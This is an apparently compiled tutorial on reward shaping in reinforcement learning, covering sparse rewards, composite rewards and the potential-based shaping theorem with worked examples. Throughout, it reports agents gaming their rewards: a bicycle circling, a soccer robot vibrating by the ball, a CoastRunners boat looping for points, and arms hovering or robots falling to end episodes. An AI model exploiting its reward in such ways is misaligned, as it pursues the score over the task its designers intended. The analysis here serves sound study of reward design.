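# Reward shaping and composite rewards in reinforcement learning

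## What reward shaping is and why sparse rewards slow learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher rewards later. People have to design the reward, and for many tasks the one that best matches the goal helps the program learn the least. For example, a robot arm that must put a cup on a shelf could receive 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 at all other times. This reward captures the task exactly, but an untrained arm moves more or less at random and may never earn the 1. Reward shaping adds a further reward, for instance for moving the gripper closer to the cup, so that the program gets feedback before it first succeeds.

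Roboticists were already shaping rewards in the early 1990s. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still lists sparse, delayed and weakly informative rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning. It compares twelve families of methods that adapt the reward, or a related form of guidance, during training.

### The vocabulary, in a corridor with three junctions

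Suppose a robot drives down a corridor with three junctions, where it can turn left or right. At each junction, one turn leads to a dead end, where the run stops, and the other leads to the next junction or, from the last junction, to a charging station. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for all other steps.

The robot is the *agent*. Its *state* is the situation it is in, which here is the junction where it stands, and an *action* is something it can do there. An *episode* is one run from the entrance to either the charger or a dead end. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always turn left" or "toss a coin".

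The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9, a robot that starts at the first junction and gets all three turns right receives its reward of 1 on the third step. That reward is delayed by two steps, so the return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

The value function V gives the expected return from a state. If the robot behaves as well as possible, V is 1 at the third junction, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the first. The function Q gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and behaving as well as possible afterwards. At the first junction, Q is 0.81 for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one. An agent that knows Q doesn't need to plan, because it can take the action with the highest Q.

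The values of neighbouring states hang together, and the Bellman equation expresses how. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

V(s) = maxₐ E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over any randomness. At the second junction, the equation gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, as expected.

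Many learning algorithms use this equation to correct their estimates. After each step, the agent shifts its estimate for the state it left towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the state it entered. The classic Q-learning algorithm does this with Q in place of V. In the simplest version, the reward's effect on the estimates spreads backwards from the charger, one junction at a time.

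### The same corridor with twenty junctions

Now suppose the corridor has twenty junctions and the reward is unchanged. This is a *sparse reward*, one that is zero or constant on almost every step and informative only on rare events such as success. All the agent's estimates start at zero, so it chooses turns at random. On average, a random run reaches the charger once in eight episodes with three junctions, but only once in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, with twenty. Even after 1,048,576 random episodes, there is a 37% chance that the agent has never reached the charger. Until it does, the agent learns nothing, because the correction rule only compares zero with zero. Each additional junction doubles the expected wait.

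Sparse rewards slow *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a reward, as well as *exploration*, the problem of finding the reward at all. After the first success, one-step Q-learning corrects its estimate for the twentieth junction only. To update the estimate for the nineteenth, the robot has to reach the twentieth again, which takes nineteen correct turns and so happens about once in 524,288 episodes. The estimate for the eighteenth is then updated when the robot next reaches the nineteenth, and so on back to the entrance. In this corridor, these further waits add up to about 1.05 million episodes, roughly as many as it took to find the reward.

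Other algorithms pass a reward back over the whole episode at once, which avoids most of the delay of passing it back one step at a time. But they credit everything the agent did in the episode, whether or not it helped. Suppose the robot also decides at each junction whether to switch on a headlamp, which has no effect on anything. Exploration is no harder, because the chance of reaching the charger is the same. But a successful episode now contains forty choices, only twenty of which mattered, and the agent can't tell which twenty from one success. It has to succeed repeatedly, with the lamp on in some runs and off in others, before it can tell.

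Laud and DeJong (2003) state in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* that the later a reward follows an action, the more decisions lie in between, and the weaker the reward becomes as evidence about that action. The number of states the agent could have reached, and of rewards that might be relevant, grows exponentially with the delay. The same action in the same state may also give different rewards by chance, so the agent needs more samples before its average is reliable.

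It can also be hard to work out which steps earned a reward even when the reward is easy to find. Bahrpeyma describes some rewards as coarse, meaning that they score a whole run without identifying the steps that helped. A single mark for a long written answer from a language model is an example. The model gets a mark every time, but the mark does not show which sentence earned it.

### Training on one reward, judging by another

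The obvious remedy in the corridor is to give the robot a small reward, say 0.1, for every correct turn. The robot then gets immediate feedback at every junction. If it repeats rewarded turns and avoids unrewarded ones, it will run into at most one dead end per junction. It therefore reaches the charger by its 21st episode at the latest, compared with about a million episodes without the extra reward.

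Rewarding a robot for each correct turn on the way to its charger requires the designer to know those turns already, in which case the robot hardly needs to learn. In practice, designers work from rougher knowledge. They may not know the route but can measure the distance to the charger, so they reward the robot for reducing it. This can mislead the robot when the corridor doubles back on itself, because a reward for reducing straight-line distance will penalise some of the correct turns.

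The *base reward* defines the task, and the designer uses it to judge the finished policy. In the corridor, it is the 1 at the charger. A *shaping reward*, written F, is an extra reward that the designer adds during training to guide learning. The *training reward* is what the agent receives, the base reward plus every added term. A training reward that combines several terms, most often as a weighted sum, is a *composite reward*. Bahrpeyma uses "shaping" only for methods that add a reward. Methods that replace the base reward with a learned substitute, redistribute it over the steps of an episode, or leave it unchanged and act directly on the policy are related to shaping, but the standard theory does not automatically cover them.

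The designer trains the policy on the base reward plus F, which is there only to help it learn, and then judges the policy by the base reward alone. The learning algorithm can't distinguish the two rewards because it receives only their sum at each step, and it adjusts the policy to make the discounted total of those sums large. This does no harm if the policy that collects the most training reward also collects the most base reward, but adding F doesn't guarantee that. Potential-based shaping, a restricted way of choosing F, is valued because it has been proven to guarantee it under certain conditions.

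### From Skinner's pigeons to Mataric's robots

The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour he wanted. He had studied the method in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), but according to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), he first shaped a behaviour by hand in 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill. He and his colleagues Keller Breland and Norman Guttman wanted to teach a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball down a miniature alley. Skinner operated the feeder himself, rewarding the bird first for looking at the ball, then for touching it, then for pecking it harder. Soon it was knocking the ball all over the box. In *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022), Skinner recalls that the result "amazed us" and that Breland gave up a promising career in psychology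 to train animals commercially.

Skinner's later account of the method describes a problem like that of the twenty-junction corridor. The behaviour he wanted was very unlikely at first, and in some cases had zero probability, so a trainer who waited for the finished act would have nothing to reward. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, he first fed it for turning slightly towards the spot. Once it did that often, he withheld food until it moved towards the spot, then until it came closer, then until it put its head forward, and finally until its beak touched the spot.

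By the early 1990s, roboticists had borrowed the idea. According to Laud and DeJong, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used shaping in 1993 to convey a trainer's suggestions to a small mobile robot. *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (Mataric, 1994) described a composite reward for a group of real robots. Mataric (1996) reasoned in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* that a robot in the physical world has several goals at once, so a designer may as well reward each of them separately. When a goal takes a long sequence of actions, the robot should also earn or lose reward for measurable progress along the way.

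Her four robots had to collect pucks and carry them to a home area. They already knew how to wander, spread out, go home and rest. They had to learn which of these to do in each of sixteen situations, defined by four yes-or-no conditions: whether the robot was carrying a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was close, and whether it was "night" by an internal clock. Some rewards followed events, with a positive reward for picking up a puck or dropping it at home and a negative one for dropping it anywhere else. Two further terms, which she called progress estimators, gave rewards while a behaviour was still going on. Whenever a robot held a puck, one rewarded it for getting nearer home and penalised it for moving away. The other rewarded it for moving away from a robot that was too close.

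The homing term was meant to help with credit assignment in particular. A robot carrying a puck might wander into the home area by luck and receive the delivery reward, which would reinforce wandering. A steady reward for approaching home reduces the effect of such accidents on what the robot learns.

Mataric compared three reward schemes, running twenty fifteen-minute trials of each, and measured how much of a policy she had worked out by hand was learned by the robots. With a single reward for delivering a puck, they learned at most a third of the policy. With rewards for all the events, they learned at least half, and adding the progress estimators raised this to at least two thirds. Changing the weights of the reward terms didn't make learning faster or more stable, which she attributed to the subgoals being independent.

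The ordering is plausible, but the robots differed in more than their rewards. The single-reward robots used Q-learning, whereas the others used a simpler algorithm that added up the rewards for each pairing of situation and behaviour, so the first gain can't be attributed to the change of reward alone. Besides giving rewards, the progress estimators ended behaviours that weren't making progress so that the robot tried another, which presumably accounts for some of the gain at the last step.

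Skinner used one kind of reward, food, and kept raising the standard for earning it. Late in training, a pigeon got nothing for merely turning towards the spot. By the end, it got food only for the finished act, so the training reward and the base reward had become the same. Mataric's robots, by contrast, kept earning reward for each approach towards home, however many pucks they had already delivered.

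Most added rewards in machine learning have been like the robots' in this respect. Laud and DeJong observed in 2003 that designers often fixed the extra rewards before the agent had made any observations, and the classical theory also assumes that the added term stays the same throughout learning. Bahrpeyma collects many exceptions, such as novelty bonuses that shrink as the agent gets to know its surroundings. But unless the designer withdraws an added reward or limits how often the agent can earn it, the agent can keep collecting it long after it has served its purpose. For example, a simulated bicycle earned its bonus for progress by riding in circles and did not reach its goal.

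## How a well-meant bonus can change the best policy

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reproduces the bicycle's circling with a row of only four states followed by a goal. Each move between the four states, forward or back, gives a reward of −1. The move from the fourth state into the goal gives 100 and ends the episode. Without discounting, an agent that goes straight from the first state to the goal gets a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. Any detour lowers this, so the best policy is to move forward in every state.

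Suppose the designer adds a shaping reward of +3 for each forward move between the four states and nothing for moving back. Each of these forward moves then earns a net reward of 2, and the direct route returns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. A step back followed by a step forward earns −1 + 2 = 1 and leaves the agent where it was. If the agent makes ten of these round trips before finishing, its training return rises from 106 to 116, while its base return falls from 97 to 77. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent earns more training reward by going back and forth forever than by finishing.

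A time limit caps the damage but doesn't remove the incentive to make round trips. With a limit of 1,000 moves, an agent that can count its moves gets the highest training return by making 498 round trips and stepping into the goal on the last move. Its training return is 604 and its base return is −899.

A smaller bonus would have been safe. A round trip reduces the base reward by 2, so with a bonus of 1 the agent would lose a net 1 on each trip and still get more reward for moving forward than for moving back. The designer can work this out on paper for a chain of four states, but in most real tasks nobody knows the total reward for every possible loop. Klassen's repair keeps the +3 bonus and subtracts 3 for each move back, which is a simple case of potential-based shaping.

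### The discount factor at which shuttling wins

Discounting favours finishing, because 100 now is worth more than the same amount spread over many later steps. The agent has most to gain from turning back in the fourth state, where it has already collected all the forward bonuses. Its two options there are worth:

Finish now: 100

Shuttle for ever: −1 + 2γ − γ² + 2γ³ − … = (2γ − 1) / (1 − γ²)

Finishing and shuttling are worth the same when 100γ² + 2γ − 101 = 0, which gives γ ≈ 0.99504. Below that value the agent should finish, and above it the agent should shuttle. Shuttling forever is worth about 49 at γ = 0.99, where finishing is much better, and about 499 at γ = 0.999.

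A common rule of thumb is that an agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. At the threshold, this horizon is about 200 steps. Shuttling earns an average of half a point per step, or about 100 points over the horizon, which equals the reward for the goal. More generally, a loop is worth more than a single reward roughly when the loop's average reward per step, multiplied by the horizon, exceeds that single reward.

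This is a problem for long tasks, where designers raise γ so that a distant success still has noticeable value at the start of the episode. As γ approaches 1, the value of the loop grows without limit, while the goal is never worth more than 100. A bonus that was harmless at γ = 0.99 can therefore make looping the best policy at γ = 0.999, with the same rewards.

### Loops that pay: a bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat

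Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point. On each lap of such a circle, the bicycle gets roughly 40–100 metres closer to a distant goal, then moves the same distance away. Like the agent in the chain, it earned reward on the way there and was not penalised on the way back. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function had rewarded the circling, and they eventually got the bicycle to its goal.

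Learning agents have since become much better at riding bicycles. In *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), an agent steers a simulated bicycle at up to 7 metres per second along assigned paths that include slaloms, lane changes and full circles.

The soccer robot comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. As Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) retell it in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the robot received a reward for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. The bonus seems sensible, since a robot that never reaches the ball can't score, but the robot earned it again with every touch. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, explains that the accumulated reward for touching eclipsed the reward for scoring, and adds that the two are hard to balance. A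 smaller touch reward would help only if a long run of touches remained worth less than a goal, which again depends on the horizon. Ng and colleagues traced well-known shaping "bugs" to the form of the added reward, not just its size. The retellings give no scores and describe no fix, so the case is a good illustration but weak evidence.

The boat-racing example is better documented. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on the game CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and they assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to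 hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This uses the term slightly loosely, because the game's score was the whole training reward. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race but gave no separate reward for finishing. The loop works the same way with or without one.

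OpenAI did not report a corrected reward for the boat. Clark and Amodei suggested the agent could learn from human demonstrations, human feedback, or many similar games in which finishing matters. They thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling, but warned that lessons from other games could carry over wrongly.

In recent work, agents still learn to repeat movements that earn a bonus without making progress. The robot in *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) is modelled on TARS, the slab-like machine in the film *Interstellar*. To make it roll, the researchers added a reward for angular velocity. When that term dominated, the robot rocked in place, which maximised its spin without moving it forward. When the reward for heading towards the target dominated, it hopped like a frog, twisting as it went. Reward shaping alone never produced proper rolling. The robot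 rolled once the researchers locked its outer joints at 90°, which turned it into a wheel of spokes without a rim. They kept the reward for spinning, but spinning now moved the robot forward.

### Hovering near the goal

An agent can also collect too much without going round in a loop. Suppose a robot arm earns 0.2 on every step that it holds a cup within five centimetres of a shelf, and 10 for putting the cup down, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, its options when it gets close are worth:

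Put the cup down: 10

Hold it there for ever: 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20

The best policy is for the arm to hover. The designer meant the bonus of 0.2 per step to guide the arm to the shelf, but the bonus stops once the arm succeeds, so putting the cup down means giving up 20 in bonuses for a reward of 10. If the arm kept earning 0.2 per step after putting the cup down, it would gain nothing by waiting.

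An agent may hover even without a bonus for being close. If every step gives a positive reward, wherever the agent is, then ending the episode means losing all the later rewards. Learning algorithms normally count everything after the end as zero. As *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out, this is useful when episodes end in failure, because the agent learns to avoid the failure. But the agent also learns to avoid reaching the goal if that ends the episode.

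*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports this effect in experiments with an imitation method in which a second network rewards the agent for resembling an expert. When the reward was always positive, the agent failed to learn the task in any environment, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. Although the network learned these rewards from demonstrations and no designer set them step by step, the arithmetic is the same as for the arm.

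### Ending the episode early

The obvious remedy for hovering is to charge the agent for each step, so that it hurries. This works if success is the only way to end the episode, as in the four-state chain. It can fail if the agent has another way out. Suppose a walking robot pays 1 per step, the goal is 30 steps away and pays 10, and falling over ends the episode. Without discounting:

Walk to the goal: −30 + 10 = −20

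Fall over on the first step: −1

With these rewards, the robot's best policy is to fall over. To change that, the designer could add a penalty of more than 19 for falling or raise the reward for reaching the goal above 29. Both figures depend on the distance, so a penalty large enough for a goal 30 steps away may be too small for one 60 steps away.

In the imitation experiments, rewards that were always negative worked better than positive ones when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In GoToDoor, a task that could end in several ways, the agent with negative rewards had shorter episodes than one with rewards designed to favour neither outcome, but it succeeded less often, so comparing the agents by episode length alone would have been misleading.

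*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair of tasks that separates the two errors. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state, which ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so the agent should keep alternating in the +1 version and end the episode in the −1 version. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes does well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version, so a designer who tests only the −1 version will miss the bias.

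Hovering and early ending both happen because the agent can affect how long the episode lasts. If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward does not change which policy is best, because every policy gains or loses the same amount. When the agent can affect the length, a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter ones.

Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* uses a reward of 0 on each step and −1 for a fall to train an agent to balance a bicycle without steering it anywhere. The agent can't collect reward by circling or escape a penalty by falling. The reward gives it no information until it falls, but an untrained agent falls often.

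### When the learner is at fault

In all the worked examples above, the odd behaviour is optimal under the reward the designer wrote. An agent may also behave oddly because it hasn't learned enough. To tell which is happening, the designer can compare the agent's training return with the return the intended behaviour would have earned under the same reward. If the intended behaviour would have earned less, the reward is at fault, and more training will only make the agent better at the unintended behaviour. If it would have earned more, the agent has failed to find it.

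The boat clearly had a bad reward, since it outscored people who were playing the game properly. A simulated soccer striker in *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) had a different problem. It settled into a local optimum, a policy that small changes don't improve although a very different one would be better. The striker collected small rewards for dribbling from far out and for moving to the ball, and then stood on the ball. The paper treats this as a case of a badly specified reward, but the rewards did favour scoring. The striker's average reward was only −0.3, while a second agent, which had to reach a set level of performance, collected more reward and averaged 74 goals to the striker's 1.7.

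The walking robot can fail in this way as well. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, walking there returns 70 after step penalties and is the best policy. But a robot that has never reached the goal has only received penalties for its steps, so falling over at once loses the least reward of anything it has tried. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, complained that an earlier reinforcement-learning bicycle had needed 1,700 practice rides and still couldn't ride in a straight line. This could reflect slow learning and doesn't by itself show that the reward favoured a crooked path.

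Some failures come partly from the reward and partly from the agent's search. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes a competition in which a simulated skeleton had to walk at a requested velocity. Moving at the right velocity earned 10, but the penalty for not moving was so low that agents settled for standing still. Walking well would have earned more, so standing still was not the best policy, but the reward gave agents little incentive to look for a better one. One team multiplied the penalty by eight and capped it at 12, which made the reward for standing still slightly negative.

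The same team tried positive bonuses for good posture and gait, but the agent pursued those instead of walking well. The team therefore used only penalties, for instance for crossed legs or unbent knees. Penalties on every step could have taught the skeleton to fall, but the team capped their sum at 9, so an agent that moved at the right velocity still earned at least 1 per step, however poor its gait.

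## Potential-based shaping and its guarantee

Subtracting 3 for each backward move repaired the four-state chain. Ng, Harada and Russell gave the general form of this repair in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state seems. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

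Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, likens the potential to a landscape laid over the states. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses it for descending. Without discounting, an agent that walks in a circle receives no net shaping reward, because it ends at the height where it started.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a shaping reward of this form to any base reward, in any task, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, given some conditions on how episodes end and on potentials that change during training. This property, called *policy invariance*, lets the designer choose Φ freely, although a poor choice may slow learning. They also proved the converse, that no other form of added reward has this property in every task.

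### The chain with potentials

Suppose the four states have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has potential 0. The base rewards are the same as before, and there is no discounting.

| | Base reward | With +3 for forward moves only | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward between the four states | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Into the goal | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| One round trip | −2 | 1 | −2 |
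| Direct route, in total | 97 | 106 | 97 |

A round trip now has a return of −2, as it did before shaping, and the direct route again has a return of 97. The agent is still rewarded along the way, because each forward move immediately earns 2. On the direct route, shaping adds a total of 9 over the first three moves and subtracts 9 when the agent reaches the goal. Even an agent that makes 498 round trips before finishing now has a training return equal to its base return, −899.

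Klassen gives the goal a potential of 9 instead of 0, so the agent keeps the shaping reward it gained on the way there, and the direct route totals 106. This does no harm in the chain because every finished episode ends in the same state and so gains the same 9. An agent that makes ten round trips before finishing gets 86, still 20 less than the direct route.

### Why every policy shifts by the same amount

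The first proof adds up the shaping rewards along a run. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and the sum telescopes. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, whatever route the agent took.

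The first of these two terms also disappears. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, it shrinks to zero, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, explain. If the run ends in a state with potential 0, it is zero from then on. Either way, the return G′ under the training reward and the return G under the base reward are related by

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and leaves the differences between policies unchanged.

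Jenner and colleagues compare this to a conservative force in physics, such as gravity. The work needed to lift a weight depends on its starting and ending heights, not on the path between them. In their calculus for reinforcement learning, the shaping reward is the gradient of the potential, just as a slope is the gradient of height.

The factor γ in front of Φ(s′) is easy to overlook, and Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out in practice. The consequence follows from rewriting the simpler formula:

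Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is harmless. The rest is an extra reward on every step spent in a high-potential state, like the reward that made the robot arm hover near the shelf. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 9, the extra reward is 0.09 per step, or a discounted total of 9 for an agent that stays there forever. If the goal has potential 0 and a base reward below 9, the agent does better by never entering the goal.

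### The same result from the Bellman equation

The second proof works state by state. For the best policy, the Bellman equation for Q is

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the average, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again, which changes nothing:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The terms r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the training reward. If Q′ stands for Q − Φ, the line becomes

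Q′(s, a) = E[ r + F(s, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q′(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With γ below 1, it has only one solution, so Q′ must be the Q-function of that task. Without discounting, the final state needs separate treatment. Shaping therefore lowers the Q-value of every action available in s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action with the highest Q-value before shaping still has the highest afterwards.

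In the fourth state of the chain, finishing gives a return of 100 under the base reward. Stepping back gives 98, because the agent receives −1 for that step and then a total of 99 for moving forward again and finishing. Shaping lowers both returns by 9, the potential of the fourth state, to 91 and 89, so finishing is still better by 2.

Klassen points out that the same identity holds for any policy, not just the optimal one. A policy that falls 2 short of the optimum under the base reward also falls 2 short under the training reward. In practice, training usually stops at a good but suboptimal policy, which a guarantee about optimal policies alone would not cover.

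The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) prove that the shift holds for tasks of fixed length by working backwards. It holds at the last step by construction, and if it holds at one step, it holds at the step before. The notes credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, which he called the transformation method, so this half of the theorem predates the paper that popularized it.

### What shaping shifts and what it leaves alone

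Reinforcement learning uses several quantities besides optimal policies, and shaping changes some of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) catalogues many of these quantities.

| Quantity | Effect of potential-based shaping |
|---|---|
| Return of a complete run from s₀ | Falls by Φ(s₀) |
| Return of part of a run, from s₀ to sₙ | Changes by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) |
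| V(s) and Q(s, a) | Fall by Φ(s) |
| Expected return of a policy | Falls by the average potential of the starting states |
| Advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s) | No change |
| Optimal policies | No change |
| Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy policies | No change |

The *advantage* measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Shaping doesn't change it, because Q and V fall by the same amount. Many current algorithms adjust a policy according to its estimated advantages. With perfect estimates, such an algorithm would make the same adjustments with or without shaping, so any difference in practice comes from how shaping affects the estimates.

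The last row concerns policies that keep some randomness. A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses better actions more often, with probabilities that depend on their advantages. A maximum-entropy policy gives up some return to keep its choices varied. Skalse and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping preserves the probability of every action under these policies, not just which action is best.

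Shaping can change how short clips of behaviour compare. In the chain, a step forward and a step back both have a base reward of −1, so neither clip is better. With shaping, the forward clip is worth 2 and the backward clip −4. Someone who learns a reward function by asking people to compare short clips can therefore get evidence for or against a shaping term that has no effect on the best policy. Comparisons of complete runs don't have this problem if all the starting states have the same potential, because shaping then subtracts the same amount from every run.

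### What the converse does and does not rule out

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the converse in full: if F is not potential-based, there is some choice of dynamics and base reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original one. This is often summarised as "only potential-based shaping is safe", which is too strong because the result concerns a task chosen after F is fixed, not every task.

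Suppose a robot can reach a room by a left door or a right door, and both routes take two steps. Under potential-based shaping, both routes collect γ²Φ(room) − Φ(start). Suppose instead that the designer's F gives 1 more in total for the left route than for the right. The adversary can then choose a base reward that makes the right route better by 0.5. A robot trained on the sum prefers the left route by 0.5, even though the right route is better under the base reward. The adversary can do this for any nonzero difference in F between the routes.

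In the original proof, the adversary can choose any dynamics, including jumps between distant states. Designers usually know more about the dynamics. In a grid world, for example, they may know that the robot moves one square at a time and be unsure only about where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues proved that the converse still holds with this kind of partial knowledge. They require only that, wherever two different next states are possible, the dynamics could let the agent choose between them. But the adversary in their version also chooses the base reward.

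A shaping reward that is not potential-based can still be safe for the one task a designer wants to solve. The smaller bonus of +1 for forward moves is safe in the four-state chain, but it is not potential-based, because a round trip collects 1 in shaping reward and returns to the same state. The converse implies only that this bonus misleads the agent in some other task, such as the same chain with a reward of −0.25 per move instead of −1. A round trip would then gain 0.5, and the agent would shuttle back and forth.

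For a single task with known dynamics, Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to the reward preserve the optimal policies. It must be possible to assign each state a number Ψ(s) such that

E[ r′ + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

where r′ is the changed reward, and the two sides are equal for the originally optimal actions and for no others. Ψ serves as the value function under the new reward. Their proof assumes γ below 1, but the undiscounted chain shows how the test works. With the +1 bonus, set Ψ to 100 in each of the four states and 0 at the goal. Every forward move gives exactly 100 and every backward move gives 99, so the bonus passes. With the +3 bonus, going straight to the goal is worth 102 from the third state and 100 from the fourth. Stepping back from the fourth state would then give −1 + 102 = 101, which is more than 100, and the bonus fails.

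This allows far more freedom than potentials do. For instance, the designer could penalise every suboptimal action by any amount. But to apply the test, the designer has to know which actions are optimal, which is what the agent is supposed to learn. Potential-based shaping is useful because it doesn't require this knowledge. It also preserves the ranking of all policies by expected return, whereas a change that passes the test may reorder the suboptimal policies. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent, since learning algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy.

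Some researchers have tried to use the extra freedom by estimating the missing knowledge during training. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that any non-trivial task has harmless shaping rewards that cannot take the potential-based form they consider. Their method accepts an arbitrary bonus and adjusts it only when it would make a worse action look better than the best one, or the reverse. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with extremely rare rewards, using a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The new method outperformed the unmodified bonus, but earlier methods that protect the optimal policy, including potential-based ones, did not. The idealised version of the method uses the true optimal values, but in training the agent has only its own estimates of them, so its protection against a misleading bonus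 is limited by the accuracy of those estimates.

### Two experiments in grid worlds

Ng and colleagues also tested whether potential-based shaping helps, which the theorem does not establish. According to Klassen, their first task was a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. At each step, the agent chose one of four directions. It moved that way with probability 0.8 and otherwise moved in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of -1, and rewards were not discounted, so the best policy reached the goal in the fewest steps on average.

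For the potential, they estimated how many steps remained. An attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, which suggests

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

Distance here means the number of squares across plus the number up or down. The potential is −12.5 at ten squares from the goal and 0 at the goal.

Every successful step towards the goal raises this potential by 1.25. Away from the walls, trying to move closer therefore gives an average training reward of −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0, and trying to move away gives an average of −2. Under the base reward, both give −1, so the agent can tell them apart only by learning what happens much later. Ng and colleagues also tried half the potential, 0.5Φ₀, which gives averages of −0.5 and −1.5, a smaller gap that still favours moving closer.

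In the second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included the number of flags collected so far. The potential used that number, n, and an estimate t of the steps needed to reach the goal:

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The task has five stages, one for each of the four flags and one for the goal. The formula assumes that the stages are equally long and that the agent is, on average, halfway through the current one. If t is 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag, reaching −2 after the fourth. It does not change between flags. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁.

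The learning curves show that the agents with shaping learned faster than those without it. Both potentials came from rough estimates of how much of the task remained, and neither required solving the task. But the grids were small and simple, and distance was a good guide to progress in the first one, so the results don't show how well shaping works when the designer's estimate is poor.

The flag potential could also fix the reward for the soccer robot that vibrated next to the ball. Suppose the designer sets the potential to 1 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 when it isn't. Without discounting, the robot earns 1 for making contact and loses 1 for breaking it, so vibrating earns it nothing overall. Kicking the ball towards the goal also breaks contact, so the robot loses the 1 it earned for reaching the ball, and only the reward for scoring remains.

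### Shaping as a starting guess

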